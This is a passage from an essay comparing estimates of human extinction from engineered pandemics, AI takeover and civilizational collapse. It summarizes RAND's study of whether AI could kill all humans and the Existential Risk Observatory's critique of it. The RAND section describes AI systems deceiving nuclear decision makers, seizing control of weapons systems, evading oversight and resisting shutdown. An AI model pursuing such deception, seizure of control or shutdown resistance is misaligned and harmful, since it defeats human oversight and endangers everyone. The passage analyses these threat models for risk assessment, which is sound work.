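| Pathogen research | Global pandemic, 0.016% to 0.8% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Terrorism | Attack that kills over 5 billion, 0.0014% | 1 in 10 | 0.014% |
| War | Biological war that kills over 5 billion, 0.0005% | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |

The multiplications are correct. The paper presents the terrorism and war figures as the two ends of a range, but they describe separate sources of risk, so the total from the power-law approach is their sum, about 0.019% per century.

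### How much weight the estimates can bear

The survey answer is more than 12,000 times the lowest figure in the table. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend using their numbers only to compare orders of magnitude. They chose the 1 in 10,000 figure to be very conservative and call it "somewhat arbitrary".

That figure and the 1 in 10 do not directly contradict each other, because they start from different death tolls. The pathogen-research model starts from any global pandemic, and the estimates in its sources range from 4 million to 80 million deaths for ordinary influenza strains and up to a billion for modified ones. The terrorism model's last step starts from 5 billion deaths. Under the power law, an attack that kills at least 4 million people has about a 1 in 350 chance of leading to extinction, and one that kills at least 80 million has about a 1 in 80 chance. From similar starting points,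 the terrorism model therefore makes extinction roughly 30 to 130 times as likely as the pathogen-research model does.

The 5 billion threshold is far beyond any recorded death toll. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, which argues for more public spending on catastrophic risks, uses the same threshold to define a global catastrophe and notes that none has ever happened, so there is no past frequency to work from. The deadliest bioterrorism attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie count, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people, so the power law has to extrapolate across nine orders of magnitude. It also has no upper limit on deaths. More than four-fifths of the probability it gives to attacks that kill over 5 billion people is for death tolls larger than the 2017 world population.

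The assumption of one attack a year is also high, because the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, while the count behind it includes hoaxes and threats. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in that count caused any deaths, and counting only that one would make the terrorism estimate about forty times smaller. However, the historical data leave out future technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard as the main source of risk, and this could make the estimate too low. They mention that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of extinction at about 50%, largely because of such technology, but Rees was giving odds on whether our present civilization would survive the century, and it could end before humanity does.

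Even with these faults, the terrorism model is useful because it gives probabilities for both endpoints. Over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, it implies about a 4.8% chance of at least one attack that kills a million people, close to Carlsmith's 5.1% for an existential catastrophe from takeover. The implied chance of extinction from terrorism over the same years is about 0.007%, so Carlsmith's figure is more than 700 times as high.

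Fewer attacks would lower both of the model's endpoints, so correcting the number of attacks would not close the gap between them. Even the pessimistic assumption that every attack killing 5 billion people leads to extinction would only raise the 0.007% to 0.07%. Most of the gap lies between a million deaths and 5 billion, because under the power law only about one in 70 attacks that kill a million people goes on to kill 5 billion.

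### Esvelt's case that the barriers are weak

A power law describes the whole range of past attacks, most of which used weapons that do not spread by themselves. The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks some pandemics could get past the defences that stop smaller attacks.

Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. This is a claim about c. How much AI adds to the danger is disputed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the warnings rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, and that experts disagree about how worried to be.

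The claims about g are in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), which Esvelt and three colleagues wrote for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). It describes two ways a pandemic could make society collapse. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a lethal disease spreads so fast that people are justifiably afraid to go to work, and essential services break down. In a "Stealth" pandemic, the disease spreads before people notice it. *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, an interview published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which almost nobody has symptoms for years and nearly everyone is infected before the first people die, so humanity would then have to find a treatment in time.

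These correspond to two of the three conditions under which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the response to a cascade to fail: the cascade moves too fast, or nobody recognizes it.

The two scenarios have different implications for e. In a Wildfire pandemic, people know at once that something is wrong. The fear that shuts down essential services also gives anyone already isolated a strong reason to stay that way, which protects some of the survivors. The larger threat to them is the collapse itself. In a Stealth pandemic, isolation is much less useful because there is no warning, and submarine crews and people in shelters may be infected before they isolate themselves. Yet a disease that reaches almost everyone may still miss some isolated peoples, some of the infected may survive, and researchers would have time to work on a treatment while most of society was still functioning. Both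 scenarios support a high g, but the 2023 paper stops at collapse, and a further argument is needed to get from there to extinction.

Esvelt also thinks better defences are possible. He wants to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect threats reliably, and prevent nearly all infections. Snyder-Beattie, who helped produce the 2017 estimates, has since argued for stockpiling protective masks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says that if a mask cost $10 and lasted 20 years on the shelf, protection would cost about 50 cents per person per year. Masks could help a great deal in a Wildfire pandemic, particularly if they kept essential workers at their jobs. They would help much less in a Stealth pandemic unless someone detected it early enough for people to put them on.

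### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. Nobody has made one, and 38 scientists, including Esvelt, warned in *Science* that nobody should make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and might not recognize mirror bacteria.

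The warning matters for the last link because the danger would extend beyond people. According to the summary in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, the technical report behind the article covers risks to humans, other animals, plants and the environment. An organism that persisted in soil and water could be what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a ubiquity risk, and one that destroyed crops and ecosystems could be what they call a habitat risk. Isolation protects people from a disease only as long as other people have to carry it to them. If the scientists are right about how widely mirror bacteria could spread, remote communities and closed shelters might offer far less protection than the usual argument about survivors assumes.

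The claim depends on predictions about an organism that does not exist, so other scientists have had reason to examine it closely. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* describes plans for meetings to review the findings and discuss prevention, with the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore among the hosts. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the *Science* article, takes the threat to humanity and most other life seriously but calls it distant and avoidable if people know about it. On that view, e could be high while c stays very low for now. Combining the e of a mirror bacterium with the c of an ordinary pathogen would be a mistake, because no single danger has both.

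### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher cited earlier for his low credence in Carlsmith's premise 5, has criticized estimates of this kind over how much value extinction would destroy and over the evidence for its probability.

The criticism about value concerns the cost calculation for which Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed their probabilities. They estimate that a century of improved health systems worldwide would cost $250 billion and assume that this would lower the risk of extinction by 1%. They also assume that, without extinction, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, so extinction would destroy 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. They round this down to 10<sup>16</sup> and calculate that saving one year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $1,600, depending on the probability used.

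Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like this inflate the value of reducing risk. Preventing extinction this century secures the long future only if humanity also survives every later century, despite other continuing dangers. If the power-law risk of 0.019% per century never changed, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting the 1.6 million years that the calculation assumes, even with no other dangers. If the survey's 2% never changed, humanity could expect to last about 5,000 years, or 1/320 of that time. A higher constant risk makes extinction this century more likely, but it also shortens the future that humanity could expect to have if it survived.

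The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. One reader of Thorstad's post thought it overconfident to say that the risk is extremely unlikely to fall to nearly zero within the next century or two. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be far below the 0.1% a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern. It cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, and the lower rate accounts for most of that average.

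This dispute affects the weight W that the first section gave to a permanent outcome, as much for takeover as for misuse. It doesn't change p, so the ranking by probability stays the same. A future of 1,000 years with 10 billion people alive at a time contains about 100 billion lives of a hundred years each. W would then be about 100,000, far below Bostrom's ten billion but still well above 312, the value at which takeover became the worse danger in the invented example.

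Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated the cost per year of life with future benefits discounted, which raises it by a factor of roughly 6,000 to 10,000. They conclude that the spending would still be worthwhile if the annual risk were above 0.0001. At their benchmark of $100,000 for a year of healthy life, however, their results imply a much lower threshold of about 3 in a million. The survey estimate is well above this lower threshold, but the estimates from pathogen research and past casualties are below it.

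Thorstad's objection about evidence applies directly to p. Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, a 2025 podcast interview about reasoning under uncertainty, covers the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Extinction from a biological attack is an extraordinary claim, and there is almost no data on the step from mass death to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in 10 rather than measuring them.

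They answer that uncertainty should not reassure anyone. When a model gives a very low probability, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than the number it produces. If there is a 1% chance that the power-law approach is worthless and the true risk is the survey's 2% per century, that possibility adds 0.02%, slightly more than the model's estimate of 0.019%. The arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad's demand for evidence then applies to the 2%, which was the median of people's guesses. To support a figure that high, someone would have to explain how an attack could reach the last survivors or keep them from recovering. Researchers at RAND have since studied that question for attacks by AI.

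## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

RAND is an American research organization best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried. They did not examine whether any system would try, the question behind most of Carlsmith's premises.

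### A hypothesis to refute

The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people regard as existential dangers.

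RAND's researchers counted only the death of the entire species as extinction, so a global catastrophe or a collapse of society did not qualify. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a scenario that leaves that many people alive does not qualify either.

The researchers gave no probabilities. According to Vermeer, forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10%, and his team doubted that such predictions help with making policy. Their work therefore doesn't provide the value of e missing from the last section's formula, but it describes the steps that any estimate of e has to account for.

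The choice of hypothesis also affects how much a negative result can prove. Finding three scenarios unconvincing does not establish the hypothesis, because a single convincing fourth scenario would refute it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might well kill everyone but leaves room for doubt does not meet that standard.

### Nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists the three routes to nuclear war that RAND's team considered. A government might build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI system might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might take control of nuclear systems without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's view that strict safeguards prevent this "at present",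 but that this could change if governments put AI models into the decision chain or the models gained unauthorized access.

If those safeguards failed, physical limits would still keep a nuclear war from causing extinction. Vermeer considers an AI that launches all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even attacks on the areas with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

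In the formula from the last section, the safeguards keep c low and the physical limits keep e low. Giving an AI system authority over launches could make nuclear war much more likely, but it would not add warheads or move people closer together.

A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* is more worried than Vermeer that nuclear war could cause human extinction. It assessed 17 threats and found that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI had "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission stresses that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. That is a strong reason to expect a global catastrophe, but Vermeer expects some people to survive. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since he says only that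 a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction.

### Pathogens

The team was less confident about disease. Vermeer points out that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But he and his colleagues judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly.

The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI system would have to infect them or kill them in some other way, after the pandemic had already killed many of the people who run power stations and data centres. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down.

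An AI that still depends on human workers therefore becomes less able to keep running as its attack kills them. The faster the pandemic kills people, the less time the AI has to find the survivors. In the last section's illustration, a hostile agent searched for isolated communities for ten years and probably found them all. On RAND's account, only a system that could power and repair itself for that long could carry out such a search.

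The report says the team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article puts it a little more strongly, calling pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

### Geoengineering

Vermeer does not think AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

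In this scenario, the difficult steps come early. Somebody would have to organize chemical production on a very large scale, evade international monitoring and conceal the purpose. Once enough gas was in the air, the heat would reach isolated communities without anyone having to find them. The report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The hypothesis was about AI, however, and The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". AI's contribution is thus least clear in the most physically convincing of the three routes to extinction, and a government that wanted to take that route might not need AI.

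The report also considers attackers who combine methods. If two methods each spared one person in a thousand, and surviving one didn't affect a person's chance of surviving the other, about 8,000 people would remain. In practice more would probably survive, because living somewhere remote protects people against many dangers at once. An attacker could offset this by aiming the second attack at survivors of the first, but only if it could still act after society had collapsed.

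### What an AI would need, and what a human attacker would need

RAND lists four things an AI system would need to cause extinction, and Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any were missing. RAND wrote the list for AI systems, so the right-hand column below is an inference from it.

| An AI system would need | Would a human attacker who uses AI need it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing human extinction | Yes |
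| Control over key physical systems | Partly, since people can also buy, build and carry things themselves |
| The ability to keep operating without human maintainers | Only for machines that have to work after society collapses |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Yes for secrecy, but persuasion matters only if the attacker needs helpers |

Human attackers have an advantage in the early steps because they can do physical work themselves, whereas an AI system needs robots or human helpers. The RAND report, as quoted in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique by the Existential Risk Observatory, calls it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future.

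Human attackers are much less likely to aim for extinction than for mass casualties. A group that wants to kill a million enemies has no reason to continue until its own members and everyone they care about are dead. Esvelt worries about cults that do want extinction, but they are a small fraction of the people who might want to use a biological weapon. A cult's members would also have to live long enough to kill everyone else, and humanity would not be extinct until they died too. If they left the last stage to machines, those machines would need to run without human maintenance, as a hostile AI would.

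An AI system with unintended goals may not pursue extinction either, since it could stop once people were too weak to interfere. RAND concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios unless some actor deliberately sought it. Vermeer allows that someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four attributes, but on his account the extinction itself would still be intentional.

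### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory published its critique a month after the report. It objected that RAND studied only three methods and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. It also doubted that researchers can predict the plans of a system much more intelligent than they are. A reader of the critique replied that even such a system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should begin by describing a strategy that would work. The three scenarios cannot show that extinction is impossible, but the possibility of an unknown method does not establish how likely extinction is.

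The critique's more important objection is that RAND's hypothetical AI tries to kill everyone while human institutions are still working, so it has to hide and act quickly. The Observatory argues that an AI would take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

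This would weaken several of RAND's requirements. The AI would already control the physical systems it needed, would have much less need for secrecy, and could keep human maintainers alive until robots could replace them. The AI might not even need to aim for extinction. RAND argues that geoengineering on the necessary scale could not happen unintentionally because it would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that no longer had to hide might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

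Yet taking control is difficult too, for much the same reasons. To seize power, an AI would first have to gain access to physical systems and deceive or overpower the people guarding them. The Dutch case is also a weak guide to permanent control. The Netherlands surrendered to a human army that had already invaded, and Allied forces ended the occupation five years later. After a worldwide takeover, there would be no outside army to intervene.

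The same reader objected that loss of control would not make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the critique had changed the question RAND set out to answer. The objection is fair about the physical limits, because an AI that controlled every government would still have the same number of warheads and face the same widely dispersed population. A member of the Observatory answered that a ruler can make one part of a population kill another, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would not need to act quickly. RAND's findings about the effects of nuclear war can therefore be right even if they are little help in predicting what could happen over centuries of AI rule.

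The Observatory also criticizes RAND for expecting an AI to need capable robots when it could hire or persuade people. According to The Sociable, the report does allow for human help. Human helpers would be useful to an AI for starting a pandemic but less useful for carrying it through to extinction, since they would be among the people it has to kill.

Vermeer and the Observatory also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals and better surveillance for pandemics. The last three would make extinction less likely whether the attacker was an AI or a person. The Observatory objects to what it calls a "wait and see" approach, and says that AI's possible role in starting a nuclear war needs urgent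 attention even if nobody expects the war to kill everyone.

### Estimates of extinction and estimates of disempowerment

The 5.4% that Carlsmith's credences give for permanent disempowerment (premise 5) does not require a single death. If h is the share of these takeovers in which everybody dies, the chance of extinction through AI power-seeking by 2070 is

5.4% × h.

The result is 0.54% if h is 10% and 4.9% if h is 90%. RAND's work gives reasons to think h is well below one, and the Observatory's argument gives reasons to think it is not tiny, but neither provides a value for h.

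Whether takeover is more likely than misuse to cause extinction depends on h and on which estimate of misuse is used. The terrorism model in the last section implied about a 0.007% chance of extinction over the same years. By that estimate, takeover would be the more likely cause if more than about one takeover in 800 ended in extinction. With the 2% from the 2008 survey, takeover would be more likely only if h were above about 37%. This second comparison is rougher because the survey covered the years to 2100 and all engineered pandemics, including accidental ones.

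Losing control can also mean something milder than premise 5. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. People might regain control after such an incident. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that for humanity to lose control, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities overlap with the requirements for physical control and deception in RAND's extinction study, but the list does not include a desire for human extinction or the ability to survive without people.

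The Lancet commission's discussion of malicious AI use covers bioweapons and cyberattacks, but Common Dreams reports that it also includes loss of control to AI systems with their own goals. Anyone who quoted the commission's verdict on "misuse" as evidence that misuse is the greater extinction risk would therefore be counting takeovers as misuse.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The estimates differ in period and conditions, and as quoted they do not separate takeover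 from misuse.

Carlsmith's 5% is not comparable to these figures, because someone could accept it and still think extinction is far less likely. Anyone who gives estimates as high as these three also needs to explain how the last survivors would die. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, has acknowledged that he needs to explain this better. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

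## Whether a collapsed civilization would recover

An attack could be an existential catastrophe without killing the last isolated communities if the survivors never rebuilt civilization. Whether misuse could cause a permanent catastrophe this way depends on whether mass death would make civilization collapse, whether the survivors would stay alive, and whether their descendants would rebuild. These questions need separate answers because the evidence for each is very different.

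### Does mass death cause a collapse?

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020) defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government. Scholars of past societies often use a milder definition. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. The Western Roman Empire arguably collapsed in Tainter's sense, but nothing in history comes close to meeting Rodriguez's definition.

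Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere even if half of humanity died, because four billion people could probably keep critical systems running in some regions. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to fail once 40% of people have died or stopped working, though she found no written source for this. A reader of her post called a worldwide collapse in this case "nonsensical", arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants.

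Another reader replied that workers would stay home if a pandemic were on course to kill half the population, and that soldiers could not replace them. Essential services fail this way in Esvelt's Wildfire scenario. If the reply is right, a disease could cause a collapse with fewer deaths than the first reader's argument suggests.

Modern systems may also fail together because they depend on one another. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which participants ran simulated power companies that each supplied ten cities. Companies that shared surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten. Manheim's *Systemic Existential Risk* suggests that such fragility may even be inevitable. But the danger should shrink once a collapse has happened, because a failure elsewhere cannot bring down groups that depend on nobody else.

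### Would the survivors stay alive?

Rodriguez estimates how likely each of three catastrophes is to lead to extinction within about a generation if it causes a collapse. The table applies her percentages to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share killed, with an example | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, a pandemic | 4.1 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
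| 90%, a nuclear war | 820 million | Major infrastructure damage, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely", 1% to 10% |
| 99.99%, a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 820,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely", roughly 11% to 30% |

The 1% to 10% range for her second case comes from a reader of her post. She writes that the extra obstacles in the last case raise her estimate by 10–20%, and the 11% to 30% range treats that increase as percentage points. One sentence in her post calls extinction "fairly likely" in that case, but this contradicts the rest of her argument, and a reader flagged it as an apparent slip.

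In the 50% case, she expects a violent struggle over the remaining supplies to reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million. They could live on existing stocks for a year to a decade or more, and use this "grace period" to learn to farm, fish and hunt. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. The reader who rejected a worldwide collapse also disputed her projected death toll, noting that food production per survivor did not break down after the Black Death.

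People without local knowledge can starve where others thrive. Rodriguez discusses European expeditions that died out among well-fed local populations, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic. To test whether books could help, she looked in a popular survival handbook for the facts the explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them.

In the 90% case, the cold is the main problem. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern. Farming might still be possible in Australia and New Zealand, and the cooling would last ten years at most. Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive. She cites David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organization that studies how to feed people after disasters. He replied that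 he did not expect extinction either, but thought its probability was "non-negligible".

After a 99.99% loss, each survivor would have plenty of supplies, at least until the supplies spoiled. Finding other survivors and withstanding droughts, storms and disease would be harder. Rodriguez expects these problems to reduce the population to tens of thousands. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

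None of her cases closely matches an engineered pandemic that kills 99% of people and leaves 82 million alive. Such a pandemic would not destroy roads or power stations or cool the climate, so the survivors would be better off than after a nuclear war with the same death toll. But the pathogen might persist, and people would have good reason to avoid strangers.

### How few people are enough?

The minimum viable population is the smallest population that can sustain itself. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, so 820,000 survivors would be at least 820 times the minimum, and 82 million at least 82,000 times.

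Part of the evidence for such low numbers is genetic. Rodriguez cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but still grew quickly. A reader pointed to a lower estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks 100 people living fairly close together would be enough, partly because groups of about 70 seem to have colonized both Polynesia and the Americas.

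Those founders already knew how to live off the land. Another reader noted that the usual definition of a minimum viable population also requires it to withstand natural disasters and chance swings in births and deaths. That is a stricter requirement than genetic diversity alone, so the true minimum after a catastrophe could be well above 1,000.

The survivors also have to be within reach of one another. If 820,000 people lived in groups of ten, there would be 82,000 groups, each too small on its own. Rodriguez calculates that a group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find the next one, assuming that people are spread evenly and want to meet, though after a pandemic many would not. She still thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation, because larger communities can divide up work.

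Rodriguez's main argument against extinction is that every group would have to die out. As in the earlier example of twenty isolated communities, she multiplies the groups' chances of dying out, which assumes that their fates are independent. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for a group of that size, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 4,600. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a group's chance of surviving is 1% or 10%, and nobody has data that could settle this.

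The assumption that groups die out independently is equally important. If there is a 5% chance that something kills every group, such as a disease that persists in wild animals on every continent, the chance of extinction is at least 5% no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if groups tend to fail together. Her estimate for this case, at least 11%, is far above 1 in 4,600, so she is presumably allowing for shared failures or for survivors who live in only a few places. For example, the same calculation gives 17% for eight groups of 100,000 that each have an 80% chance of dying out.

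One reader thought that most of the extinction risk from war came from future arsenals, which might include millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones that hunt survivors. The fates of different groups of survivors would then be linked, because the same drones would be hunting all of them.

### What history can and cannot show

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and around a tenth of the world's population, according to a video transcript by A Happier World. That makes it a global catastrophe by one of the definitions in the first section, but it did not lead to a permanent collapse. Rodriguez notes in the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that Europe was doing reasonably well within a few hundred years. Labour became so scarce that the poorest workers could demand higher wages.

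This gives reason to hope for recovery after a 10% population loss worldwide, or even a 50% loss in one region, but both are far below 99%. For a more extreme case, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. That matches the death toll in Rodriguez's nuclear case, but Europeans were conquering the survivors at the same time, so the case cannot show how well a population would recover if left to itself.

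Hiroshima's recovery suggests that people can repair infrastructure quickly. The atomic bomb wrecked about 90% of the city's buildings, yet Rodriguez recalls that trains were running again on about the second day. But the rest of Japan still had engineers, fuel and spare parts.

Regional collapses are limited evidence about recovery from a worldwide one, because they left other societies intact. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the Eastern Empire survived and other societies flourished, so later Europeans had neighbours to trade with and learn from. After a worldwide collapse there might be none. *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection that includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk, presents many of the mechanisms behind collapse as constant throughout history. Even if that is right, a society that collapses for a familiar reason could lack the outside help that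 earlier societies had.

Population growth is easier to calculate. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate on record, a population grows about tenfold in a century. Rodriguez estimates that early farming societies would have needed about 240 years to grow that much. After a 99.99% loss, the population would have to grow tenfold four times to return to today's size, which would take a little over 400 years at the fast rate and about 960 at the slow one. But ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions projections that the world's population will start shrinking this century even without a catastrophe. Survivors who lost modern contraception and went back to farming might well have larger families than people do now, but that is a prediction about behaviour that the growth rates alone cannot support.

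### Reasons they might never rebuild

Rodriguez's best guess is that rebuilding would take a couple of thousand years at most. Ladish (2020) expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, with states doing most of the rebuilding. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely, even if 99% of the population died, though it might take centuries.

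*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides recovery into stages, from a short-term struggle for survival, through preindustrial and industrial societies, to a "time of perils" like the present and eventually settlements beyond Earth. If each of the three transitions leading back to a world like ours had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be about 86%. Someone confident that survivors could farm should therefore be somewhat less confident that their descendants would build power stations.

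**Fossil fuels.** The first industrial societies relied on easily reached coal, much of which has since been burned. MacAskill worries that a population of 80 million would find it very hard to industrialize if the remaining coal were difficult to reach, and that renewable energy would be hard to recreate at first. An optimist can answer that after a 99% loss, there would be a hundred times as much remaining fuel per survivor, along with cities full of already refined metal. But the fuel helps only if survivors can reach it, and a deep coal seam is of little use to a society without the machines to mine it. Rodriguez has since said that the conclusion of her follow-up on whether technology would stagnate after a collapse was too optimistic, but she has not given a new figure.

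**Lost knowledge.** Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without reproducing the material, and Rodriguez dates its first modern use to about 1800. Small populations can lose even basic skills, and at least one group of Tasmanians is said to have lost the ability to make fire. Books would rot within years in humid places. Rodriguez argues, however, that the most useful knowledge is usually the most widely held, so survivors might lose brain surgery but would probably keep the germ theory of disease. The severity of the catastrophe matters a great deal. If 5,000 people in the world have some essential skill, killing 99% of people would leave about 50 of them, and killing 99.99% would probably leave one or none. Manuals and surviving machines would help, as would knowing that the technology is possible.

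A reader raised the related worry that survivors might live by scavenging, which teaches few useful skills and rewards whoever controls the remaining goods. The reader noted that after the Soviet Union broke up, selling a factory for scrap was sometimes more profitable than running it. Scavenging could therefore use up the grace period that Rodriguez expects people to spend learning to farm.

A small population that took a long time to recover could face a second catastrophe in the meantime, such as an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have a chance of less than 1 in 870,000 of ending humanity in any given year. At that rate, the chance over 2,000 years is below 0.23%. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez agreed with Wiblin's suggestion of "single percentage points" for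 the same period, which is considerably higher than the historical rate implies. The higher figure may be wise, because ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, survivors might have to deal with a volcanic winter while living among damaged reactors or a persistent pathogen.

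People could also cause the second disaster. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. One reader objected that some groups might regain access to such weapons before anyone had restored treaties or a balance of power, which could make a partial collapse more dangerous than a complete one. Later, a recovered civilization would be able to engineer pathogens again. Rodriguez's main worry about slow recovery is that humanity could keep rebuilding and collapsing until a recovery fails. If each recovery had a 90% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row would succeed would be about 35%.

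**Worse values.** A rebuilt world might be rich and technically advanced but cruel or oppressive. One reader considered this a greater worry than direct extinction, and MacAskill argues that today's moral values could easily have turned out differently. But there is no strong reason to expect values to get worse, and the Black Death seems to have improved conditions for Europe's poor. A bad society would also have to be permanent to count as one of Ord's inescapable dystopias.

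### Continuation probabilities

If d is the chance that the survivors die out and f is the chance that they live on but never rebuild, given that they don't die out, the chance of a permanent outcome is

d + (1 − d) × f.

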